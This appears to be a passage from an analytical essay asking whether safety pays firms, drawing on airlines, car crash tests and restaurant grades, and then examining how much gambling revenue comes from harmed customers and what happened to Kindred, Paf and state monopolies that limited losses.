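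The research on share prices can be read in other ways. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein attribute the large movements after accidents to short-term trading and deny that these movements give airlines a direct motive to be safer. Rose notes that a weak reaction could even mean that reputation works well, since passengers who already expect a small risk have little reason to change their minds after a single crash.

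Safety and profit may also go together because profitable airlines can afford more safety. In Rose's own study of 35 American carriers, a rise of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with a fall of more than 15% in its fatal accident rate the following year. Someone who found that safer airlines were more profitable could easily conclude, wrongly, that safety had raised their profits.

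#### Why airlines don't advertise safety

The large American airlines rarely mention safety in their advertising, and statisticians can't tell their safety records apart. In Savage's economic model, by contrast, airlines compete on safety. If two airlines offer the same flight, price competition eliminates their profits, so one of them offers extra safety to passengers who will pay for it.

Savage's main explanation is that passengers could not recognise a safer airline if one existed. Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline can go years without one by luck alone, and even specialists struggle to link an airline's training and maintenance to its risk of a crash. In 1991 Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, said his company was ready to compete on safety. American had sketched out a commercial to use if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began publishing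 figures for each airline, according to *Why safety isn't safe*, a history of these campaigns on the blog Fly the Branded Skies. The FAA does not rank airlines by safety, and American never made the commercial.

Advertising safety also reminds passengers of danger, and cigarette makers had the same problem when their advertising played on health fears. In 1967 the small carrier Pacific Air Lines ran a frank newspaper advertisement about the fear of flying, and within days its head of marketing and its advertising director had lost their jobs. Kiwi International advertised its "perfect safety record" in the mid-1990s, and a few years later the FAA shut it down for safety violations. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports one aviation security expert's view that the bombing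 of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 finally persuaded the industry to drop the word "safe".

Airlines defend their silence about safety as a form of cooperation. "Airlines do not compete on safety," the head of their American trade association told the Senate in June 2026 (Sununu, 2026, *Close Calls*). Instead, they share data on mistakes and near misses. This is a real benefit of not competing, since airlines might be less willing to share the data if a rival could use it in an advertisement.

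The silence can also hurt airlines that invest in safety. William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, described a "gentlemen's agreement" among airlines not to criticise each other's safety efforts. Many leading airlines go far beyond the legal minimum, he warns in *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss 2010), but a competitor that does only the minimum has lower costs and can threaten to drive them out of business. If he is right, flying owes much of its safety to rules and shared standards. Rose's review fits this view, reporting that the passenger fatality rate of small commuter airlines fell by more than half after the FAA tightened their rules in the late 1970s.

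### Cars

In the autumn of 1955, Ford made safety the main selling point of its new cars. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to impale the driver came as standard. Ford also offered front seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors at cost, for $25, according to Time's *New Models*. It invited its competitors to join a safety campaign, but not all were willing.

The campaign faded within months. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad*, The Henry Ford's museum note on one of the advertisements. A decade later, Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that carmakers still cited the 1956 Ford as proof.

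The sales figures don't really support the idea that safety frightened Ford's buyers away. American car sales as a whole fell in 1956 after a record year, so a drop at Ford proves little by itself. Chevrolet, Ford's closest competitor, is a better comparison. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* says that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, and that it kept the safety features after 1956. Most buyers simply weren't interested in safety, and Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* says that few wanted to spend money on belts and padding.

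Buyers' indifference is still a problem for a firm hoping to profit from safety. Ford made no money on options it sold at cost, so the campaign could pay only by selling more cars, which it apparently didn't do. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* lists several theories about why Ford gave up, including an often-told story that executives at General Motors, Chevrolet's owner, talked Ford out of it. If the story is true, General Motors may have feared that the campaign would make people nervous about cars in general, much as airlines worry that advertising safety would make people nervous about flying.

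Buyers in 1956 had only Ford's word that its cars were safer. That changed in the late 1970s, when the American government began crashing new cars into a barrier at a set speed and publishing the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added its own ratings in 1995, and Euro NCAP began rating cars in Europe in 1997. One of the first cars it tested, the Rover 100, received a single star, and Rover stopped making it by the end of that year. The design dated from 1980, however, so Rover may have been close to dropping it anyway.

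Carmakers respond to these tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their designs over the next few years, but often only on the side the institute tested. In 2016 it crashed seven small sport utility vehicles on the passenger's side, all of which had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the same rating.

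It is harder to show how much buyers care about safety. A car with a new top safety rating has often just been redesigned, so its sales may reflect greater comfort, lower running costs or better looks. Manufacturers may also be responding to bad publicity or the prospect of new regulation rather than to buyers. Still, they would have less reason to spend money on a voluntary test if they thought no buyer would look at the result.

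Injury in a car crash is sudden and obvious, but a driver who breaks a leg can't tell whether another car would have prevented it. Crash tests let buyers compare how well cars protect their occupants before choosing one. They give buyers less reason to care about people outside the car than about those inside, and for decades the American star ratings covered only the people inside. A heavier vehicle can protect its own passengers while doing more damage to whatever it hits.

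### What these markets have in common

In all three markets an outside body measured safety, and buyers responded most clearly where that body published a simple result for each product. The Los Angeles cards show this best, because customers had years to reward clean kitchens without them and did not. A county law created that reward, so the case shows that a government can make safety pay, which is a weaker finding than safety paying without intervention. The outside body can be private, like the Insurance Institute, but someone other than the seller has to measure safety.

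Firms also focus on whatever the published measures cover. Restaurants clustered at the lowest score that earned an A, and carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that was tested. A poor measure can therefore reward firms for safety that customers don't receive.

The rewards were also modest. An extra 5.7% in revenue will cover a cleaner kitchen, but not a measure that costs a firm a quarter of its sales. The protective firms did not drive out the rest, either. By the end of 1998, about 70% of Los Angeles restaurants were scoring above 90, so an A no longer set a restaurant apart from most of its competitors. These cases support the weak version of the claim much better than the strong one.

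Customers in these markets could also act on what they learned without giving up much. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade can eat at another, and a nervous passenger can usually book with another airline. Above all, unlike a betting company, these firms had no income to lose by preventing the harm, since food poisoning, for example, doesn't increase a restaurant's sales.

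## How much gambling revenue comes from people who are being harmed?

An example shows how much income a betting company could lose by protecting its customers. Suppose it has 1,000 customers. Thirty are problem gamblers, whose gambling causes serious harm, and each spends £10 a week. The other 970 spend £1 each. The problem gamblers are only 3% of customers but supply £300 of the company's £1,270 weekly revenue, or 23.6%. If a protective measure halved their spending, the company would lose £150 a week, and its other customers would have to spend 15.5% more to make up for it. More generally, if harmed customers supply a share *s* of revenue and a measure cuts their spending by a fraction *k*, everyone else has to spend *ks*/(1 − *s*) more to replace the lost revenue. If the measure halves problem gamblers' spending, that increase is less than 6% when they supply a tenth of revenue and 50%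 when they supply half.

These numbers are fairly realistic. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, classified 2.4% of adults as problem gamblers in 2025. *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys from France, Germany and Quebec in which problem gamblers spent 7 to 11 times as much as other gamblers. With those multiples, the share in the example would be between 17.8% and 25.4%.

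### Surveys, accounts and bank records

Most estimates come from surveys that ask people how much they spend on gambling and screen them for gambling problems. British researchers usually use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 1 or 2 low risk. Researchers add up the spending of everyone above a chosen score and divide the total by the spending of the whole sample.

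Online gambling companies know how much each customer loses, but their records don't show who is being harmed, because a £5,000 loss that could ruin one person might barely affect another. Account data can therefore be used to measure revenue concentration, meaning how far revenue comes from a small share of customers, but not how much comes from problem gamblers.

Bank records cover all the operators that a person pays electronically, though they miss cash. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Young and Louderback, 2025) examined the transactions of 650,502 gamblers in the United Kingdom. The median gambler lost £95 in 2022, while small groups, about 3% of gamblers, gambled far more heavily. But bank records don't show who is being harmed either, so researchers still have to ask. *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm* (Zendle and Newall, 2024) combined people's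 bank data with their PGSI answers. This is probably the most promising method, but the samples are still small. Heirene and Newall (2026) had only 424 gamblers when they used data of this kind to test the British threshold for checking customers' finances.

Britain has no official estimate of the share of gambling revenue that comes from people who are being harmed. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, said in *Casino revenue from problem gamblers*, a reply to a freedom of information request, that it held no such figure for any particular gambling activity. Yet licensed companies have to send the Commission their own estimates, which remain confidential, according to Vixio's *Online Casino Depends On Risky Gamblers, UK Study Suggests* (2022). Both statements could be true if companies estimate the share for their whole business rather than for each type of gambling.

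### The main estimates

In *Gambling Harm* (2020), a House of Lords committee attributed 25% of the gambling industry's profits to problem gamblers, who were fewer than 1% of adults, and another 35% to the 4% of adults at low or medium risk. The committee's summary combines the two groups to claim that 60% of profits come from 5% of people, though more than half of that 60% comes from people who were not problem gamblers. The committee's breakdown of profits by type of gambler also covers only online gambling. Landman Economics, a consultancy, gave the committee a more cautious estimate that problem gamblers supplied 20% of online profits and moderate-risk gamblers another 17%.

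Wardle and colleagues followed a group of British people who bet on sports at least monthly. They asked 3,865 people about their gambling in the three months before the pandemic, and 2,980 of them about August to October 2020. The sample included too few problem gamblers to analyse separately, so the researchers combined them with moderate-risk gamblers. The combined group was 13.1% of the sample and accounted for 28.5% of its spending before the pandemic. In August to October 2020, it was 14.1% of the sample and accounted for 43.5% of the spending.

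The most detailed American figures come from a report for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), based on a survey of the state's adults in spring 2023. The survey used a different screening test, the Problem and Pathological Gambling Measure. Problem gamblers were 1.8% of adults and accounted for 21.5% of reported spending on legal gambling. Their share was 12.4% for lottery products, 21.4% for online casinos, 36.6% for physical casinos and 51% for sports betting. At-risk gamblers, another 4.9% of adults, accounted for 49.1% of all spending.

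| Share of reported spending | Connecticut 2023, problem gamblers | Britain early 2020, PGSI 3 or more | Britain late 2020, PGSI 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 12.4% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Sports betting (online only for Britain) | 51.0% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Online casinos | 21.4% | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| All gambling | 21.5% | 28.5% | 43.5% |

The two surveys roughly agree that lotteries depend least on people with gambling problems, but they disagree about sports betting and online casinos. In Connecticut, problem gamblers' share of spending was more than twice as high for sports betting as for online casinos. In Britain, online casinos depended far more than sports betting on gamblers with high problem-gambling scores. The British figures also include moderate-risk gamblers, but this can't easily explain the reversed order.

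### Why the estimates disagree

#### Small samples

Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement. The Connecticut survey was completed by 5,239 adults, a response rate of 12% (Volberg, 2024, *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*). If 1.8% of them were problem gamblers, that is about 94 people, only some of whom would have bet on sports. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*, an article on GamblingHarm.org, predicts similar figures for other states with online sports betting. The 51% estimate is too uncertain to support that prediction.

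A few very heavy gamblers can also distort a small sample. In the first British period, the 140 online casino players who scored 3 or more spent an average of £1,573 in three months, but their median spending was only £40. One respondent reported spending at least £100,000, more than two-fifths of all online casino spending in the sample. Wardle and colleagues kept such people in because some gamblers do spend that much. With the extreme cases removed, the high-scoring group's share of spending exceeded its share of players by 21.5 percentage points, down from more than 50. Online casinos still depended heavily on high-scoring players, but the figure of about 90% needs this caveat.

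The product estimates were also unstable over time. For online sports betting, the high-scoring group's share rose from 11.9% to 40% within the same year. Dependence on problem gamblers is unlikely to have more than tripled in a few months, though the football calendar and the return of live sport may have contributed to the rise.

#### What people remember, and what they count as spending

People are bad at remembering what they spend on gambling. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) describes a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the previous 30 days. Only 4.1% gave an answer within 10% of the true figure. Heavy gamblers tend to underestimate their losses (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024, *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*), which would make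 surveys understate the share of gambling revenue that comes from problem gamblers.

Surveys also define spending in different ways. Wardle and colleagues believe that most of their respondents reported the money they had staked, but a company's revenue is only what its customers lose, and most stakes come back as winnings. Forrest and McHale found that British operators kept 8.7% of the money staked on bets and 4.2% of the money staked on casino games, slots and bingo. A pound staked on a casino game therefore earns a company about half as much as a pound staked on a football match, but a survey that adds up stakes counts both equally. This probably exaggerates casino players' share of the British total.

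#### Who counts as harmed

The choice of whom to count can change the result even more. SBC News (2026) reports that, besides the 2.4% of British adults who were problem gamblers in 2025, 3.5% were at moderate risk and 7.8% at low risk. Including moderate-risk gamblers more than doubles the group, and adding low-risk gamblers as well makes it almost six times as large. In Connecticut, including at-risk gamblers raises the share of spending from 21.5% to 70.6%. Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports that 90% of revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem or at-risk gamblers, but the headline mentions only problem gamblers.

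The narrow definition excludes too many people to test the claim that safety pays. It leaves out moderate-risk gamblers, although some are already being harmed and a loss limit would affect many of them. The widest definition is too broad because it includes people with a score of 1, who may have felt guilty about a bet once or twice. A company could protect them without losing much income. Even the revenue share for problem gamblers includes everything they spend, including the occasional lottery ticket that does them no harm.

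Researchers also disagree about how many problem gamblers there are. *New GSGB data*, by the campaign group Gambling with Lives, reports that the Gambling Commission's newer survey found a rate of 2.5%, while older health surveys had typically found about 0.5%. The industry challenged the higher figure, and the Commission commissioned experiments from Patrick Sturgis of the London School of Economics, who found that people reported more problems when surveyed online. Gambling with Lives attributes the lower figures to the presence of an interviewer.

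In the example at the start of this section, five problem gamblers among the 1,000 customers would supply 4.8% of revenue, while 25 would supply 20.4%. The real difference would be smaller if the additional people the newer survey identifies spend less than the other problem gamblers. But a company that believes the older rate could easily conclude that protecting problem gamblers would cost it little.

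### High spenders and VIP schemes

Account data don't depend on gamblers' memories, and the samples are much larger than in surveys. Forrest and McHale obtained records for the year to June 2019 from 139,152 British accounts at seven companies, which together held 85.5% of the country's online betting market. They ranked customers by the amount they had staked. The top 1% supplied 37.4% of revenue, the top 5% supplied 66.9%, the top 20% supplied 89.2%, and the bottom half supplied 0.51%. In ordinary American companies, the top 20% of customers supply about 67% of sales on average.

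An average customer in the top 1% was therefore worth more than 3,600 times as much to these companies as an average customer in the bottom half. This explains why operators run VIP schemes, which give their heaviest customers bonuses and other perks to keep them gambling. A scheme that selects people by how much they lose will probably include many problem gamblers, even if the company isn't trying to find them. The House of Lords committee heard of companies offering inducements to vulnerable people who they knew could not afford to continue. It blamed some of these cases on a failure to make basic checks and others on deliberate conduct. The Gambling Commission has since introduced rules to deter companies from using VIP status as an incentive.

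Not every high spender is harmed. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of people who exceeded recommended gambling limits experienced harm, and they accept that some of the heaviest gamblers are "healthy and wealthy". But the risk rises with spending. Customers in the top 1% each staked more than £70,000 that year and typically lost a few thousand pounds, when the median household's disposable income was £29,400. Many may also have lost money at other companies, which one company's records would not show.

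Revenue is less concentrated in Norway, where the state-owned operator Norsk Tipping limited losses to 20,000 kroner a month in 2019, about €1,700. Rossow and colleagues examined the records of 39,995 customers and found that the 1% who lost most accounted for 17.9% of losses. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because lotteries, which spread losses over many people, produced about two-thirds of the Norwegian total.

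Comparing similar products gives a better idea of what the limit may have done. In Norsk Tipping's online casino, which offers mainly slot games, the top 1% of players accounted for 16.3% of losses. The top 1% in Britain accounted for 40.7% of revenue from online slots. This suggests that restrictions can make a casino much less dependent on its heaviest players. But in one of Norsk Tipping's sports betting games, which had the same monthly limit, the top 1% accounted for 30.8% of losses, close to the 34.9% for sports betting in Britain. The Norwegian casino's compulsory breaks and slower games may therefore have mattered too.

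### The industry's objections

A gambling company can get much of its revenue from problem gamblers even if they are a small share of its customers. In the earlier example, they are 3% of customers but provide almost a quarter of revenue. Gambling companies usually reply that most of their customers gamble safely, which may be true but doesn't show how much revenue comes from problem gamblers. In a statement published by PoliticsHome, the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's British trade body, accepted that there were about 300,000 problem gamblers but stressed that the vast majority of the nearly 30 million adults who gamble each year do so safely.

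The stronger criticism of the surveys concerns their samples. People who join online panels for small payments tend to report more gambling problems than random samples do, and a sample of regular bettors leaves out occasional ones. Wardle and colleagues checked their panel against the Health Survey for England, which selects people at random, and found similar rates of moderate-risk and problem gambling among regular gamblers. The panel's rates were noticeably higher for some products, including casino table games, so the researchers did not emphasise those results.

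A gambling company profits most from a customer who loses as much as possible for as long as possible, and that can do a great deal of harm without ending in bankruptcy. Companies can argue that they gain nothing from ruining a customer, who will then have no money left to bet. The House of Lords committee accepted this, but added that companies have "every incentive to keep them gambling, even when problems are looming".

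These objections make any single percentage doubtful, especially for one product, but it is still unlikely that problem gamblers are a negligible source of income. The broad estimates for problem gamblers alone, from the House of Lords committee, Landman Economics and Connecticut, are all between 20% and 25%, although they cover different places and use different methods. Older national estimates cited by Wardle and colleagues range from 15% in the United States to 40% in Australia. All of these are far above Kindred's own figure of 3.3% for high-risk players.

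### Can other customers replace the money?

If problem gamblers supply between 20% and 25% of revenue, a company that halves their spending needs its other customers to spend about 13% to 17% more. The account data suggest this would be difficult. If the British companies halved the spending of their top 1% of customers, everyone else would have to spend 30% more to replace the lost revenue, or twice as much if the companies did the same for the top 5%. Light gamblers could replace very little of it, since doubling the spending of the bottom half of customers would raise revenue by only about 0.5%. Most of the money would have to come from moderately heavy gamblers, and pushing them to spend more could create new problem gamblers.

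Alcohol producers also depend on their heaviest customers. In *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (2018), which Forrest and McHale cite, Bhattacharya and colleagues describe how the industry could replace some of this income by persuading moderate drinkers to buy more expensive brands with higher profit margins. Someone who drinks one bottle of wine a week can switch from a £7 bottle to a £12 one without drinking more. Betting companies have no real equivalent, because a £10 bet on the same team at the same odds is the same product everywhere. They can improve their apps and sports coverage, but to earn more from an existing customer they generally need that customer to lose more.

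## What happened to gambling operators that limited losses?

In February 2021, Kindred Group, the company behind the Unibet betting brand, promised to give up all income from harmful gambling by 2023, according to its *Kindred sees a sequential decrease in revenue from high-risk players* (2023). Kindred expected to benefit from this. According to *Our journey towards zero*, a page on the website of its current owner, FDJ United, "sustainable" customers bring loyalty and high profitability, while harmful customer relationships lead to falling revenue and low profitability.

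### Kindred's promise

Kindred missed its target and made little progress towards it. Harmful gambling supplied 3.3% of its revenue in every quarter of 2022 except the third, when it supplied 3.8% (SBC News, *Kindred edging back towards sustainability target with 3.3% in Q4 2022*, 2023). The share was 3.1% in the second quarter of 2023 (SBC News, *Kindred*, 2023), rose to 3.3% in the third and ended the year at 3.1% (Kindred Group, *Kindred's Journey towards Zero numbers demonstrate sustainable long-term progress*, 2024).

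The French lottery company FDJ, now FDJ United, bought Kindred in late 2024. FDJ had set its own online lottery the less ambitious goal of getting less than 2% of revenue from high-risk players by 2025. FDJ United's *Our Online Betting & Gaming Activity's Journey Towards Zero* puts the harmful share for the online betting business at 3.2% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.9% in the second. Zero is still the aim, but the company's *Our OBG's journey towards zero* now calls it a "long-term commitment" and gives no date.

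These percentages depend heavily on how the company defines harm. It counts three groups of customers:

- those who tell the company they have a gambling problem, for their last 30 days of activity
- those who exclude themselves from its sites for six months or more, for the 30 days before they do so
- those whom its monitoring software places in the highest risk group, but only for the days on which the software flags them

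Suppose a customer loses £500 a month for two years and then self-excludes. If the software never flagged this person, the company counts £500 of the £12,000 as harmful revenue, or about 4%. It counts none of the losses of a customer who is in trouble but never says so, self-excludes or triggers the software.

The software scores customers against the criteria that psychiatrists use to diagnose gambling disorder. It puts customers in the highest risk group if they meet six or more criteria, although psychiatrists diagnose the disorder at four. FDJ United classes customers who meet four or five as medium risk and doesn't count them in the harmful share. These customers supplied another 1.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

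A company that assesses itself this way can improve its figure by failing to notice harm. Better software might raise the share by identifying more people, so the fall from 3.3% to 2.9% could mean less harm or less detection. The target was also nearly impossible to meet under this definition, because somebody will always lose money in the month before self-excluding. The figure is too weak to overturn the much higher estimates from surveys.

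The company also reports that the share of customers who gamble less riskily after it contacts them rose from 87.4% at the end of 2023 to 94.1% in the second quarter of 2025. But the software flags people when they are gambling unusually heavily, and many of them would have slowed down anyway. Without a similar group that the company did not contact, nobody can tell how much the contact achieved.

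### What happened to its revenue

Kindred's fourth-quarter results show that its revenue grew 13%, from £1,068.7 million in 2022 to £1,210.5 million in 2023 (Kindred Group, 2024). Kindred Group's *Annual and Sustainability Report and Accounts 2023* (2024) cites forecasts that the Western European market, where Kindred earned most of its money, would grow by about 4.5% a year from 2023 to 2028. Kindred may therefore have gained market share in 2023, though it fell about a quarter short of its own revenue target of £1.6 billion. But the growth doesn't show that giving up harmful revenue pays, because Kindred had not given it up.

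FDJ United's results from 2025 are more informative, because governments forced the change. In the first nine months of that year, its revenue from online betting and gaming fell 12.9% to €675 million. Revenue fell 45.7% in the Netherlands and 22.9% in the United Kingdom, even though the number of active players in these markets rose significantly. The company blamed higher taxes and stricter implementation of the rules.

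Taxes explain little of the fall in these two countries. The Dutch levy rose from 30.5% to 34.2% of what players lost, which by itself would have cut the company's revenue by about 5%. Britain did not raise its tax on online casino games until April 2026. Most of the fall probably came from the stricter rules, although the company may also have lost some of its heaviest customers to competitors. The company had more customers but much less revenue, as one would expect if a large part of its revenue had come from a few heavy gamblers and lighter gamblers could not make up the difference.

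In the first half of 2026, online revenue fell another 7.4% to €431 million. Higher taxes accounted for €24 million of the €35 million decline, and players' losses were flat. FDJ United (2026) also wrote down its online business by €135 million and began reviewing which markets to stay in. Outside the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, players' losses grew 6.6%. The company's troubles are therefore concentrated where governments tightened the rules or raised taxes, and can't be blamed on the promise to reach zero.

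Flutter's record is no easier to interpret, since it introduced its own limits when stricter rules were already on the way.

### Do customers who set limits stay longer?

The best direct evidence that protecting gamblers helps an operator keep them as customers comes from Kindred's records. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Voluntary Limit-Setting on Gamblers' Loyalty*, Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019) took a random fifth of Kindred's customers and studied the 165,622 who had gambled in the first three months of 2016. Of these, 8.3% had set a limit on how much they could deposit or lose. A year later, 60.9% of the limit-setters were still gambling with Kindred, compared with 46.2% of the others.

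Heavier gamblers were more likely to set limits, so Auer and colleagues sorted customers into ten equal groups by the size of their bets. Limit-setters were more likely to stay in every group. The gap was 3.8 percentage points among those who bet least and 17.8 points in the seventh group. Among those who bet most, 58.6% of limit-setters stayed, compared with 45.8% of the others. Auer and colleagues concluded that the limits were the most likely cause, and that companies should encourage customers to set them.

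The data do not fully support this conclusion. Sorting customers by bet size removes little of the selection effect, because bet size barely predicted who would stay. Among customers without limits, between 41% and 49% stayed in every bet-size group. How often people gambled and how long they had been customers probably matter more. Someone who expected to gamble every week had more reason to set a limit than someone who opened an account for one football match, and would have been more likely to stay whether or not they set one.

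The statistical model, which used age, sex and limit-setting, was also poor at predicting who stayed. Given one customer who stayed and one who left, it would correctly identify the stayer 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Auer and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not an experiment and that they had no data on customers' incomes or their gambling on other sites.

Kindred funded the study by paying Neccton, the company where Auer and Hopfgartner worked, and Neccton subcontracted Griffiths. Auer and Griffiths also advise gambling companies on social responsibility. The paper discloses all of this. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but Kindred had an obvious interest in the result.

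A customer who stays longer may also spend less. The same researchers followed about 49,500 Kindred customers in *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner, 2020). Among the heaviest gamblers, those who had set limits gambled significantly less money a year later than those who had not. This makes the effect on profit uncertain. If limits caused the share of heavy gamblers who stayed to rise from 45.8% to 58.6%, Kindred would have 28% more of them a year later, but it would earn less from them overall if each spent more than 22% less. Few people set limits in any case. According to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, only 1.31% of the customers in the 2020 study did so.

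#### A randomised test

An experiment can separate the effect of limits from differences between the people who set them and those who don't. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports one run with Paf, an operator owned by the government of the Åland Islands, a self-governing region of Finland. Paf's website randomly assigned new customers to four groups. It invited three groups to set a deposit limit, either at registration, just before their first deposit or just after it. The fourth group got no invitation but could find the tool in the settings. For 90 days, the researchers followed the 4,328 customers who mainly played slot games.

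The invitations led many more customers to set limits. Only 6.5% of customers set one without an invitation, compared with 21.9% of those invited after their first deposit and 45% of those invited at registration. But invited customers lost and deposited as much money as the others, and gambled on as many days. Even among the most active tenth, the invitations made no measurable difference to losses. If limits made customers much more loyal, the invited groups should have gambled on more days, since they contained up to seven times as many limit-setters.

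The trial also shows that comparing people who choose limits with people who don't is misleading, because the apparent effect of a limit depends on who sets it. Customers who set a limit without being invited to lost more than uninvited customers who set none, perhaps because they already knew they had trouble stopping. But among customers whom Paf invited before they had deposited any money, those who set a limit and kept to it lost less than those who set none.

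Ninety days is too short to rule out an effect on loyalty over several years. The trial also tested an invitation to set a limit, not the limit itself, and more than half of the invited customers set none, so it could have missed a small effect. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral post, but it had little to gain from a finding that its tool did not reduce losses. On the whole, the trial is stronger evidence against the loyalty claim than the Kindred studies are for it.

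The limits in the trial were also easy to escape, because customers chose the amount themselves and could raise or remove it with seven days' notice. Other mild measures have had similarly small effects. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* found that compulsory one-hour breaks did not significantly change how much British online casino players later deposited or bet. A measure like this costs a company almost nothing, probably because it barely changes what customers do.

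### Paf's compulsory cap

In September 2018 Paf began to introduce a cap of €30,000 on what any online customer could lose in a year. Customers could choose a lower limit but could not exceed the cap. Paf competes with private operators in several countries, and SBC News' *Paf passes €200m revenue mark in 2025* (2026) describes restrictions that Paf's competitors have not adopted. Paf is therefore probably the closest thing in gambling to a real test of the claim that safety pays.

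The cap cost Paf money immediately. Its result for 2018 fell 16%, and SoloAzar's *Fewer high rollers leads to a lower result for Paf* (2019) quotes its chief executive, Christer Fahlstedt, attributing the drop entirely to lower earnings from "big players". Fahlstedt said he was proud of the result. When Paf cut the cap from €20,000 to €17,500 in 2023 and added a lower one for customers aged 18 and 19, it expected to lose about €7 million a year (Paf, 2023), or roughly 4% of its revenue. It reduced the cap again to €16,000 in 2025 and €15,000 in February 2026.

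Paf still grew. Its revenue rose from €111.8 million in 2018 to €214.5 million in 2025, and its profit rose from €24.6 million to €57.2 million. 2025 appears to have been its best year for revenue but not for profit, although SBC News calls it the strongest year in the company's history. Focus Gaming News' *Paf sees strong results despite tightening responsible gambling measures* reports that earnings fell 18% to €54 million in 2024, mainly because of taxes, which implies about €66 million in 2023.

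These figures show that a company can limit losses before its competitors and still do well, but not that the limits caused the growth. Online gambling as a whole expanded over these years, and Paf might have grown faster without a cap. Its own estimates suggest this, since it treats every reduction as a cost.

The cap is also very high. The top 1% of British online customers typically lost a few thousand pounds a year with one company, so a limit of €15,000 would not affect most of them. Someone on an ordinary wage could lose half their income without reaching it. Paf says that revenue from customers who lose less than €8,000 a year rose 17.5% in 2025, but that group includes people who lose nearly €8,000, which is not light gambling. Paf says it wants to lower the cap to €8,000, which would be a much harder test, but it has set no date. Fahlstedt told SBC News (2026) that Paf was prepared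 to turn down revenue from unsustainable gambling, but only "step by step".

Paf's ownership also matters. Its owner, Åland's government, spends the profits on public purposes and can choose to accept a smaller profit. Shareholders in a listed company might have replaced a chief executive who proudly announced a 16% fall in profit.

### Limits at state monopolies

A monopoly can set limits without losing customers to a licensed competitor. Norway's Norsk Tipping applies its loss limit of about €1,700 a month to every customer. Ivanova and colleagues report that in 2018 its Finnish counterpart, Veikkaus, had limits of €1,000 a day and €2,000 a month, but only for fast games. Customers also had to choose a deposit limit when they registered, though they could make it as high as they liked. Over a year, both monthly limits allow larger losses than Paf's present cap. But they take effect sooner,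 since a yearly cap alone would let someone lose €15,000 in a week.

A monopoly's total revenue is a poor measure of what such limits cost, because much of it comes from lottery players, few of whom come near the limit. Comparing Norway with Finland is a little more useful. *Does the System Matter?* (Marionneau, Mandolesi and colleagues, 2022) reports that public revenue from gambling was worth about 2.2% of the Finnish government's tax revenue before the pandemic, while in Norway it was worth 0.6% of the national budget. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Norway's greater wealth, and partly to lower gambling volumes and less reliance on highly addictive games such as slot machines. Norway therefore seems to have accepted lower gambling revenue in exchange for a safer system, which a state can choose to do.

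People who run these limits don't generally think a company could afford to impose them alone. For *'Of course we make money'* (2025), Newall, Whybrow and Torrance interviewed 11 people who worked on safer gambling at ten operators in Europe and North America, nine of them state-owned. Some operators had a monopoly, and others had lost theirs and now competed with private companies. One interviewee said their operator tried to persuade competitors to make similar changes, since an operator that made them alone "would be out of business".

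The interviewees did see some commercial benefit in protecting customers. One said that stricter rules could increase customers' trust, and others described limits as a way to keep a healthier set of customers. Their operators telephoned people who showed signs of risk, and one interviewee said that many of those customers then lowered their limits or took a break. British companies overwhelmingly contact such customers by email, which Newall and colleagues say is less effective. Several interviewees also knew of private operators that restrict customers who win too much, so these companies evidently can limit a customer's betting and readily do so when it saves them money.

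The interviews are evidence of what insiders believe, and the interviewees had reason to make their employers look good. Newall and colleagues recruited most of them through personal contacts and interviewed no gamblers. But the remark about going out of business is more credible than the praise, because it doesn't make the operator look good.

### Do strict limits send customers to unlicensed sites?

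Gambling companies often warn that strict rules will drive customers to unlicensed websites, which pay no tax and don't have to protect their users. Newall and colleagues note that British operators have used this argument against financial checks and advertising restrictions. Private operators used a similar argument to help end the monopolies in Sweden and Finland, saying that customers were already gambling elsewhere and that the state should license the companies they were using.

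Unlicensed gambling is common. Veikkaus, the Finnish monopoly, held only 67% of Finland's online market in 2018, and unlicensed sites had an estimated 18% of Norway's. If loss limits were the main reason people used these sites, their share should have been larger in Norway, where the limit covered every game, than in Finland, where it covered only the fast ones. But Norway also tries to block payments to unlicensed sites, so the comparison isn't decisive. Both estimates come from the monopolies' annual reports, and the monopolies have an interest in how large the unlicensed market appears.

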